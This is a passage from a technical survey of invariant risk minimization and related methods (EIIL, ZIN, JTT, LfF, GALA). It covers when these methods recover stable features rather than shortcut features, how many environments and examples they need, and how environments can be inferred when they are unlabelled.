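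Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, separates the conditions for tabular data without hidden common causes. He calls a set of variables invariant if the distribution of the label given those variables is the same in every environment. He proves that the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of the label and none of its direct or indirect effects, provided that three conditions hold:

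- No environment changes the label's own mechanism.
- The environments disturb the label's relation to every set that includes one of its effects.
- They also disturb its relation to every set that leaves out a direct cause.

If the second condition fails, an effect of the label can appear stable. If the third fails, a method can exclude a real cause. Patel simulated this with a mechanism that levels off, so that a large shift in one cause can push the label into a range where the other causes no longer affect it. In that simulation, keeping only the variables common to all sets that passed the test, as invariant causal prediction does, left almost no variables. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds a similar requirement that shortcut features must not exactly compensate for an omitted stable feature.

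Even when all three conditions hold, many sets of variables are invariant. For example, adding an indirect cause to the direct causes need not break invariance. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set, so a method for finding causes has to favour small sets. In principle, the extra variables do not harm prediction, because they add no information about the label once its direct causes are known.

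### IRM's linear guarantee

The original IRM paper contains one main guarantee, Theorem 9, which covers linear models. The label depends on stable features $Z_1$, and the input is a linear mixture of these and other features $Z_2$:

$$Y^e = \gamma^{\top} Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$, but $Z_2^e$ may correlate with both. Some linear function of the input must recover $Z_1^e$. Let $d$ be the number of input variables and $r$ the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent quantities that it keeps. The theorem requires the training environments to lie in *linear general position*, which has two parts. There must be more than $d - r + d/r$ of them, and for every nonzero vector $x$,

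$$\dim \operatorname{span}\big\{\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]\big\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} > d - r$$

Under these conditions, a predictor built on a representation of rank $r$ is invariant across the training environments if and only if it is invariant across all environments.

The second part of the condition concerns a linear rule whose coefficients differ from those of the stable rule by $x$. The vector in braces is half the gradient of this rule's squared error in environment $e$. A classifier is optimal given the representation only if this gradient lies entirely in directions that the representation discards, and there are $d - r$ such directions. If the gradients from the different environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions, they cannot all lie in the discarded directions, so only the stable rule itself, with $x = 0$, meets this requirement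 in every environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that environments picked at random from a continuous range almost never violate the second part of the condition once there are enough of them. The first part, which sets a minimum number of environments, is more demanding. For a linear model on MNIST images, with 784 pixels and a representation of rank 10, it requires 853 environments. The paper calls the theorem pessimistic. In simulations with 20 input variables, half of them stable, three environments were enough for IRMv1 to estimate the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM, whereas the theorem requires more than 12 even at rank 10.

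*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) points out a gap in the theorem. The theorem assumes a representation of a given rank, but nothing connects that rank to the IRM objective. It also doesn't establish what happens with fewer environments than it assumes.

### A background described by three numbers

Rosenfeld and colleagues answer this for a simple model of classification. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1, with the same frequencies everywhere. The stable features $Z_c$ and the shortcut features $Z_e$ both scatter around a mean that depends on the label:

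$$Z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(Y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad Z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(Y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary between environments. The input is a function of $Z_c$ and $Z_e$ that loses no information, and each environment has unlimited data. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if this function and the representation are linear, and the environments meet mild conditions, the best predictor using only stable features is IRM's optimal solution if and only if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions.

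Suppose three numbers describe the background of a photograph: greenness, brightness and roughness. Cows ($Y=1$) and camels ($Y=-1$) are equally common, and each number has variance 1 around its mean. In the first environment, greenness averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, while brightness and roughness average 0 for both. In the second environment only brightness differs between the animals, and in the third only roughness does.

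None of the three numbers is stable, but their sum is. In all three environments it averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with variance 3. Let the animal's shape be a fourth number, the stable feature, which also averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels but has variance 1. The best classifier given the shape and the sum is then the same everywhere. It chooses "cow" when

$$2 \times \text{shape} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{sum} > 0$$

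This rule is right in 88% of cases in each training environment, compared with 84% for shape alone. It satisfies IRM's constraint and has the lower risk, so IRM selects it. ERM restricted to linear rules finds the same rule, because the three numbers play symmetrical roles in the pooled data. If a new environment reverses all three relations, so that each number averages −1 for cows and 1 for camels, this rule's accuracy drops to 50%, while shape alone still reaches 84%.

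Suppose there is a fourth training environment, in which greenness and brightness each average 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and roughness averages 0. The sum of the three features now averages 2 for cows, so the old classifier gives it too little weight. No other weighted sum works either, because the first three environments force the three weights to be equal and the fourth requires two of them to add up to the value of a single weight. All three weights must therefore be zero, which leaves IRM with only the shape.

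The fourth environment has to differ enough from the others. If each number had averaged one third for cows and minus one third for camels, the sum would again have averaged 1 for cows and −1 for camels, so the environment would not have ruled anything out.

The construction does not depend on these particular numbers. Each environment imposes one equation on the weights of the three shortcut features, so the equations can usually be solved for three environments but not for four. Theorem 9 would require more than seven environments here, with four inputs and a representation of rank 1, so the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues is a considerable improvement. They also show that the shortcut can replace the stable feature entirely. If shape averaged only 0.5 for cows and −0.5 for camels, a classifier using shape alone would be right in 69% of cases, and one using the sum of the background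 numbers would be right in 72%.

A simulation by Rosenfeld and colleagues with six shortcut dimensions closely matched the theory. With fewer than six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM, and both failed when the shortcut reversed. With more than six, IRM did far better. The researchers had to tune the penalty weight and learning rate carefully, because training often collapsed to the ERM solution.

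Zhou and colleagues reach the same number by a different method. In their linear model, one more environment than there are shortcut dimensions is enough to identify the stable features, if the differences between environments cover every shortcut direction. They note that fewer can be enough when the shortcuts vary in a more structured way. Real datasets may fall well short of the general requirement. For example, the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues was trained on data from only two hospitals, and its shortcut probably had many dimensions because the hospital could be identified from most parts of the image.

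### New environments unlike the training ones

In a linear model, each new environment removes some of the remaining wrong solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this fails for nonlinear representations. They construct a predictor that looks invariant in the training environments but behaves like empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in other environments.

If the background has 100 dimensions, each with variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from the mean for its label and environment. If we draw a ball of radius 14 around each of these means, fewer than one in ten million training examples fall outside all the balls. A predictor could use only the stable features inside the balls and apply ERM's rule, which uses all the features, outside them. It would violate invariance on so few training examples that its IRMv1 penalty would be close to zero, and on those few it would have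 a lower risk than the stable rule. In a new environment whose means lie 20 units from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor uses the shortcut. If the shortcut's relation to the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM unless the training environments nearly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should also do well. But their theorem proves that a predictor can score well on the IRM objective without improving on ERM, not that training finds such a predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) also points out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise where the training data lie. On Colored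 MNIST, both colours occur with both labels in every environment, so a network cannot detect from an image that it comes from outside the training environments, and IRM can succeed even though the test environment is far from the training ones.

Kamath and colleagues give conditions under which invariance across the training environments extends to unseen ones. Suppose the inputs and labels take finitely many values and their distribution depends on some parameter, such as how reliably colour predicts the label. If this dependence is analytic, meaning that its behaviour on any small interval determines it everywhere, then almost any two training environments are enough to identify every true invariance. If it is only continuous, even infinitely many may not be enough, because the distribution could follow one pattern throughout the training range and another beyond it.

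IRM can select the wrong predictor even when all the invariances it finds are real. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the average label given either one is 0.3 times its value in every environment. Either feature alone gives an invariant predictor, but the two together do not. The first feature is 0, and so uninformative, in a third of cases in every environment. The second is 0 in less than a third of cases in every training environment, but in nearly all cases in some other environments. IRM selects the second because it has the lower training error, although the first has the lower worst-case error. IRM requires the relation between feature and label to stay the same across environments, but it does not require the feature to be informative equally often.

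### A non-invariant predictor that IRMv1 accepts

IRMv1 has a further problem because its penalty measures only whether rescaling a model's output would reduce the error. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, and a label, each equal to 1 or −1. Shape differs from the label in 10% of cases in every environment. Colour differs from it in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

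The table gives each predictor's output when the shape is 1. The outputs change sign when the shape is −1. The loss is half the mean squared error, and the data are unlimited.

| Predictor | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if colour disagrees | Loss in training environments | Loss in test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
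| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM ignores colour. IRMv1 relies on it even more than ERM does, and increasingly so as the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows.

The penalty for this predictor is zero because two errors cancel. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.95 when shape and colour both equal 1, so the output of 0.96 is slightly too high. When shape is 1 and colour is −1, the average label is 0.38, so the output of 0.29 is too low. Scaling all outputs up would worsen the first error and reduce the second by the same amount, so the gradient is zero. The gradient changes linearly with the reliability of colour, so if it is zero in two environments, it is zero in every environment of this kind.

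Adding environments therefore never rules the predictor out. IRMv1 stops selecting it only if exact IRM's predictor has the lower training loss, which requires colour to disagree with the label in at least about 29% of training cases on average.

The damage in this example is limited because all three trained predictors have the same sign as the shape. They therefore make identical yes-or-no decisions, err in 10% of cases in every environment, and differ only in confidence. The failure also requires shape to be wrong in less than about 14.6% of cases, which excludes the original Colored MNIST, where it is wrong in 25%. When Kamath and colleagues trained standard networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the problematic settings, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. The failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately. They also found a similar failure for the loss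 usually used in classification.

These results are in tension with a proposition that Fokoué (2026) restates in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, that any solution to the IRM objective recovers the causal features if the environments are sufficiently diverse. Fokoué only cites earlier work as proof, and IRM's inventors proved their guarantee only for linear models. He defines sufficiently diverse environments as those that "span the do-distribution", roughly, ones that cover what interventions could produce. This is close to assuming that the training data already contain every kind of change the model will meet. The proposition does not specify how many environments are needed. In practice, Fokoué recommends the IRMv1 penalty, which admits predictors that exact IRM excludes.

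### How many examples each environment needs

In finite samples, no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which shape disagrees with the label in 25% of cases. They then change the three rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and change the reliability of colour by similar amounts. Sampling errors of this size would be normal with around 7,500 examples per environment. After these changes, the only predictor that satisfies IRMv1's strict constraint is the one that always outputs 0.

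The penalty weight has to be large enough to discourage the shortcut but small enough to allow for sampling error, because a very large weight makes training collapse to a constant predictor. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the weight.

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that whether IRM has an advantage over ERM depends on the kind of shift. If only the distribution of inputs changes, IRM has nothing to correct, and both methods approach the same predictor. IRM is not expected to do better with scarce data in this case, because for large classes of models the two methods need almost the same number of examples, and the bound on that number is slightly higher for IRM.

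If the shortcut is anti-causal or shares a hidden cause with the label, ERM converges to a predictor that uses the shortcut, even with infinite data. IRM gets close to the stable predictor, given enough suitable environments. Because the two methods approach different predictors in these cases, the comparison doesn't establish that IRM needs fewer examples to reach the same one.

IRM still requires many examples and environments. In the bound that Ahuja and colleagues prove for linear models, halving the distance to the stable predictor takes 16 times as many examples. If the label depends on the stable features through a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of environments must grow as the number of inputs raised to the power $p$.

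Ahuja and colleagues tested four versions of Colored MNIST with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. In one version, they selected images by whether colour matched the label, and left the labels free of errors. Shape alone then determined the label, so there was no invariance for IRM to restore, and IRM and ERM did about equally well. IRM did better than ERM in the other three versions, where colour was anti-causal, confounded or a mixture of the two. But with confounded colour alone, IRM's error rate was 45%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, while ERM's was 70%.

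Zhou and colleagues add the diversity of the environments to the calculation. Their diversity parameter $\gamma$ measures how far the average of a shortcut feature, at given values of the stable features, moves between environments. Let the stable features span $k$ of the $d$ input dimensions, and let there be $m$ environments with $n$ examples each. If diversity is high enough and the problem is statistically well behaved, the best possible method has an average squared error proportional to

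$$\frac{k(d-k)}{nm}$$

The numerator is the number of values needed to specify which $k$-dimensional space is the stable one. When the environments differ only in how the label affects the shortcut features, there is also a threshold for the number of examples per environment:

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{m\gamma^2}$$

Well above this threshold, the error shrinks steadily as data accumulate, but well below it, every method has cases where the error stays above a fixed level. Zhou and colleagues call this change a phase transition.

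Doubling the number of environments halves the threshold number of examples per environment but leaves the total unchanged. Doubling the diversity cuts the total to a quarter. In simulations with 20 features, four of them stable, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% (chance level) to 100%.

The threshold formula requires variation in every shortcut direction, which a large $\gamma$ does not guarantee. In the example with three background numbers and three environments, each number varies a lot but their sum does not.

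In practice, however, more diversity is not always better. Patel notes that strong interventions move the environments into different regions of the input space. If an environment has no data in a region, nobody can check whether inputs there relate to the label as they do in other environments. In his simulations, two natural tests of invariance wrongly rejected the true set of causes in 49% and 100% of cases, against an intended 5%. The best design he found had error rates of 6% to 9%. Environments therefore have to differ in how the shortcut relates to the label while still containing comparable inputs.

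### When the search takes too long

Even with suitable environments and ample data, finding the stable features may take too much computation. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether two environments share a non-trivial invariant predictor, even when all relations are linear. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

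NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which might be rare or contrived. Zhou and colleagues instead construct random problems in which a single stable direction involves only a few of many input variables. The data identify this direction uniquely, and an exhaustive search finds it from a polynomial number of examples. However, any polynomial-time algorithm that succeeded with so few examples would also solve another statistical search problem, which they assume to be hard. The construction works with only two environments, so the difficulty does not come from comparing many environments.

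The result depends on that assumption, which was inspired by the planted clique problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. However, Zhou and colleagues do not derive the assumption from the known hardness conjecture for that problem.

In the simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search has to check only 4,845 sets when selecting four of 20 features, but it would have to check about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ when selecting ten of 1,000.

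Shortcut features are much easier to separate from stable ones when every shortcut feature's correlation with the label visibly changes across environments and no stable feature's does, because a simple screening of correlations is then enough. Zhou and colleagues think that Colored MNIST and Waterbirds roughly meet this condition. On a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images, IRM was 10 percentage points less accurate than a network trained on images without colour, but the gap was 2 points with 2,000 images. A shortage of data therefore probably explains more of IRM's difficulty on Colored MNIST than the computational barrier does.

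## Learning invariance when environments are unlabelled

Many datasets do not record which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that inputs and labels alone are then not enough to identify the stable features. Methods that infer environments from pooled data therefore need an additional assumption or additional information. Most assume that a network learns the shortcut before the stable feature, while others use side information such as the time or place of each recording.

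### Two processes behind the same data

In Lin and colleagues' example, two binary features predict a binary label $Y$. The feature $X_1$ stands for the shape of a digit and $X_2$ for its colour. Two different processes, each with two environments of equal size, match the features to the label at these rates:

| Process | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
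| Shape is stable | $X_1$ (shape) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is stable | $X_2$ (colour) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is stable | $X_1$ (shape) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour is stable | $X_2$ (colour) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In both processes, the stable feature produces the label with some error, and the label then produces the shortcut feature. Mismatches between each feature and the label occur independently. Whichever feature is stable, both match the label in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of the pooled cases. Only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

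The pooled distributions are identical, so an algorithm given only pooled data cannot distinguish the two processes. Whether it chooses shape or colour, it is wrong when the other feature is the stable one. With environment labels, IRM can keep the feature whose match rate is the same in both environments.

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. Take any pooled distribution of inputs and labels in which some features $X_v$ are stable and others, $X_s$, are shortcuts. There is always another process that generates the same distribution but has different stable features, including at least one of the original shortcuts. When there is a single stable feature, the proof simply reverses the roles. It draws the shortcut features first, then the label given the shortcuts, then the stable feature given both:

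$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)$$

The product is the original distribution, but the former shortcut now causes the label. More data would not help, because the theorem holds even when the distribution is known exactly. However, the two processes need not be equally plausible, so a method can still succeed if it starts from a correct assumption about which one generated the data.

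Lin and colleagues confirmed this with images. Colored MNIST follows the process in which shape is stable. They used the rates in the table to build a second version with the roles of shape and colour swapped, so that colour is stable. In each test set, the shortcut matches the label in only 10% of cases.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST (shape is stable) | Mirror image (colour is stable) |
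|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the stable feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

ERM relied mainly on colour in both datasets, and environment inference relied on shape in both. Only IRM, which used the environment labels, did well on both without prior information about which feature was stable.

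### Environment inference

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced the method in the table, EIIL. It starts with a *reference model* $\tilde\Phi$, usually a network trained by ERM. With this model held fixed, EIIL gives each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. It then adjusts these probabilities to make IRMv1's penalty on the reference model as large as possible:

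$$\max_{q} \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w \cdot \tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\|$$

Finally, it trains a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or any other method that needs environment labels.

Proposition 1 in the EIIL paper describes the ideal case, with binary features and a reference model that uses only the shortcut. The split that most violates invariance then puts every example whose shortcut agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. On Colored MNIST, colour would always match the label in one environment and never in the other. Shape would still match the label 75% of the time in both, because its errors are independent of colour's, so IRM would keep shape.

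This contrast is much sharper than the one between the original environments. In Creager and colleagues' experiments, EIIL reached 68.4% on the test set, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments.

The same reasoning explains why EIIL fails in the mirror-image case. Colour is still the better predictor in the pooled data, so the reference model still relies on it, and EIIL still splits the data by whether colour predicts the label correctly. IRM again keeps shape, which is now the shortcut.

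Creager and colleagues found that EIIL depends on its reference model by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. EIIL matched or exceeded IRM when more than 20% of the labels were flipped. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour, so ERM learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded rule that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

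The reference model does not have to rely entirely on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues combined EIIL with group DRO, which minimises a model's loss on its worst-performing group. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. EIIL worked better there with a reference model that was not fully trained, and Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks use easy features such as the background early in training. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO with the true groups.

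### Treating mistakes as evidence of the shortcut

Other methods do without environments and give extra weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) base their method on the finding that a correlated attribute harms a network only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. They coloured MNIST digits so that colour and digit corresponded in 99% of training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, a network trained to recognise the digit was 50% accurate, compared with 96% for one trained on unbiased images. When the task was to recognise the colour instead, the correlation did almost no harm. In the digit task, the loss on images that fitted the correlation quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell.

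Learning from failure (LfF) uses this difference in timing by training two networks together. The first is deliberately biased. If $p$ is the probability that it gives to the correct label, its loss is the *generalised cross-entropy*

$$\frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. Examples that the network already predicts well therefore have more influence than in ordinary training, which strengthens whatever it learned first. The second network trains on the same examples with the weights

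$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_B(x) + \mathrm{CE}_D(x)}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_B$ and $\mathrm{CE}_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network. Suppose that the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 95% and the second network gives it 60%. The weight is then about 0.09. If the probabilities are 5% and 40%, as might happen with a digit in an unusual colour, the weight is about 0.77.

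When 99.5% of the training images fitted the correlation, LfF raised accuracy on unbiased images from 35% to 63%, slightly above the 60% that group DRO reached with colour labels. It helped much less on Lin and colleagues' two datasets. It reached 21.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST, only 7 points above ERM, and 74.2% on the mirror-image dataset, 6 points below ERM.

*Just Train Twice* proposes a simpler method, JTT. It trains a network by ERM for a limited time and collects the training examples that the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the same data, with each misclassified example repeated many times. JTT assumes that a network with limited training fits the examples that follow the shortcut and misclassifies those that contradict it. If the first network trains for too long, it may fit every example and leave no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when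 the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse with much shorter or longer training.

The errors on Waterbirds revealed the shortcut, but imperfectly. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the errors, and the errors included 87.5% of all such images. Waterbirds on water were also over-represented, by a factor of 2.4, although they fit the correlation. The researchers suggest that this is because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Without the waterbirds on water, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of its benefit probably came from correcting the class imbalance.

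JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO across Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity photographs), CivilComments and MultiNLI (sentence pairs). It used group labels only for validation, not for the training examples.

### Supervision through the validation set

Designers usually choose settings such as the stopping point and the weight on misclassified examples by comparing models on a validation set, a sample not used for training. If each validation example has a group label, such as "waterbird on land", they can choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. *Just Train Twice* reports how much its own method and LfF depend on these validation labels. On CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender.

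| Method | Dataset | Worst-group accuracy when tuned for average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy when tuned for worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | Waterbirds | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| JTT | Waterbirds | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| LfF | CelebA | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | CelebA | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Both methods did worse when tuned without group labels than ERM did when tuned with them (ERM scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA). However, few labels were needed. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% with 119 validation images, though only 76.0% with half as many.

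These few labels provide information missing from the pooled data. In Lin and colleagues' example, groups defined by label and colour favour a rule based on shape, because a rule based on colour fails completely in the groups where colour and label disagree. Groups defined by label and shape favour a rule based on colour for the same reason. Whoever defines the groups has therefore already decided which feature is the shortcut. Creager and colleagues also used worst-group validation accuracy to tune every method, including EIIL, on CivilComments.

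Two later methods replace the group labels in the validation set with inferred ones. One of them, *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023), trains two classifiers, each on a random half of the training data. Each classifier learns to imitate the other's confident mistakes on examples the other has not trained on, which pushes both towards the shortcut. The method chooses its hyperparameters by counting the imitated mistakes, then uses the trained classifiers' mistakes to divide both the training and the validation data into environments. The paper reports that standard methods perform as well with these environments as with human labels.

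In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) retrain only the last layer of an existing network, using equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples from each class. They assume that high-loss examples come mostly from minority groups. To choose among the retrained models, they use EIIL to split part of the validation data into environments, then select the model with the best accuracy in the worst inferred environment.

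This approach does not require anyone to know about every shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two independent shortcuts and provided group labels for only one. Methods that used fewer group labels were better at reducing reliance on both shortcuts, since the labels focused training on the known one.

Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies when the validation groups are inferred, however. If a reference model relies on colour and EIIL splits the validation data by that model's errors, a rule based on colour has zero accuracy in one of the environments, while a rule based on shape has 75% accuracy in both. Selecting models by their accuracy in the worst environment would then favour shape in both Colored MNIST and its mirror image.

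### Auxiliary variables

Lin and colleagues' remedy, ZIN, requires additional variables $Z$ recorded with each example, such as its date or location. Suppose environments 1 and 2 in their example are different years. We can then use the year to tell which feature is invariant, because the match rate of only one feature, colour or shape, changes between years.

ZIN does not need to know in advance how $Z$ divides the data. It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns each example, possibly in fractions, to one of $K$ environments. Let $R_k$ be the contribution of environment $k$ to the average loss, $\Phi$ the representation, $w$ the shared classifier, and $w_k$ a classifier trained for environment $k$ alone. The objective is

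$$\min_{w,\,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\, w_1, \dots, w_K}\; R(w, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_k(w, \Phi) - R_k(w_k, \Phi) \big]$$

Each term in square brackets measures how much an environment would gain from having its own classifier. The maximisation is meant to find the split with the largest gain, and the minimisation to find a representation that leaves little to gain under any split.

In the process where shape is stable, the best shared classifier that uses only colour has a cross-entropy of 0.423. Separate classifiers for the two years would lower the average to 0.413, so the penalty is only 0.010. Switching from colour to shape would raise the loss by 0.140, so ZIN selects shape over colour only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 14. If $\rho$ could split the data by whether colour matches the label, as EIIL does, the penalty would be 0.423.

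However, ZIN deliberately prevents $\rho$ from using the label. Its guarantee requires two conditions, stated here in terms of $H$, the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach with the given information:

- For the stable features $X_v$ and every possible split, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Once the stable features are known, the environment adds nothing about the label.
- For each shortcut feature $X_s^k$, some split satisfies $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C$ for a constant $C > 0$. At least one split therefore exposes the shortcut as unstable.

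Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the stable features, provided that every feature adds some information about the label and that adding a feature never cancels the penalty on a shortcut. Under similar assumptions, they also prove that both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, ZIN discards some stable features, and if the second fails, it keeps a shortcut. The proofs cover selection from given features and extend to linear mixtures of features, but they do not cover representations learned by neural networks.

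The first condition fails if $\rho$ can treat every example separately. It could then put all positive examples in one environment and all negative ones in the other, which would make even a stable feature appear unstable. Lin and colleagues say EIIL violates the condition in this way because it gives each example its own weight. EIIL can still work when its reference model uses only colour, because the resulting split leaves shape stable, but nothing guarantees that the reference model will use only colour.

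Choosing $Z$ requires causal knowledge. Lin and colleagues advise against any variable that is a direct cause or effect of the label. If a path in the causal graph connects $Z$ to the label, the stable features must block it. Checking this directly requires knowing the stable features, and Chen and colleagues object that the requirements cannot be verified without further assumptions.

In a simulation, the shortcut matched the label in 99.9% of cases in the first half of the time period and 70% in the second. With time as $Z$, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4%, close to the 85.5% for IRM with the true environments. ERM reached 57.3%. EIIL reached 16.8%, probably because its reference model used both the stable feature and the shortcut.

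ZIN's results on real data depended heavily on the choice of $Z$. In one task, a model recognised smiles in CelebA photographs, with gender as the shortcut. Lin and colleagues gave ZIN other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one annotation, worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. In another task, a model classified land cover from satellite data and was tested on Africa after training on other continents. Accuracy was 58.3% for ERM, 64.8% for EIIL and 66.1% for ZIN with latitude and longitude. With climate variables instead, ZIN reached only 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to climate carrying information about land cover, which violates the first condition.

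### The parallel result for graph data

Chen and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for graph data such as molecules. Suppose the stable part of a graph fails to match the label in 20% of cases in every environment, while the shortcut part fails to match it in 10% of cases in one environment and 30% in another. In the pooled data, both parts fail to match the label in 20% of cases, so swapping their roles would leave that data unchanged.

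They conclude that learning invariance without environment labels requires at least two assumptions. *Variation sufficiency*, which IRM also requires, means that every shortcut's relation to the label varies between environments while the stable part's does not. *Variation consistency* means that the stable part predicts the label either better than the shortcuts in every training environment or worse in every one.

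Chen and colleagues state that variation consistency also resolves Lin and colleagues' example, but this does not follow from the numbers. Colour is the better predictor in every environment of both processes, so each process satisfies both assumptions, yet the two still produce identical pooled data. Chen and colleagues' proof that their method works uses further assumptions, including that the size of the stable part is known and that the data can be divided into two subsets whose shortcut parts share no information once the label is known.

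GALA trains an assistant model by ERM and divides the graphs by whether the assistant classifies them correctly. It then looks for the part that graphs with the same label have in common across the two subsets. On artificial graphs where the shortcut part was the better predictor (90% against 70%), GALA reached 72.5%, ERM 42.7% and EIIL 39.7%. Where the stable part was better (80% against 60%), GALA reached 84.3% and ERM 77.3%. This is good evidence that GALA can work in both situations, but no two of the artificial datasets had the same pair of percentages with the stable and shortcut parts swapped. On six datasets for predicting how strongly drug molecules bind to their targets, GALA improved on ERM by between 0.8 and 3.8 points.

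### Recent discovery methods

Some recent methods look for structure in the inputs. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) estimates which features are stable and which are environmental, and uses K-means clustering to infer the environments. This relies on the clusters reflecting real differences between environments. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) considers recorded trajectories of physical systems, where even the number of environments is unknown. It assigns trajectories to environments so as to minimise the training objective, whereas EIIL and ZIN choose the split that maximises the penalty on the current model.

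Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, still use side information, inferring environments from auxiliary variables much as ZIN does. They say they are not proposing a new way to discover environments. Their method gives more weight to difficult examples within each environment and uses the same weights to measure both accuracy and invariance. In simulations, using the weights for both raised worst-group accuracy by 3 to 8 points compared with using them for accuracy alone. All methods in that comparison received the true environments, so the gain does not show whether the method infers environments well.

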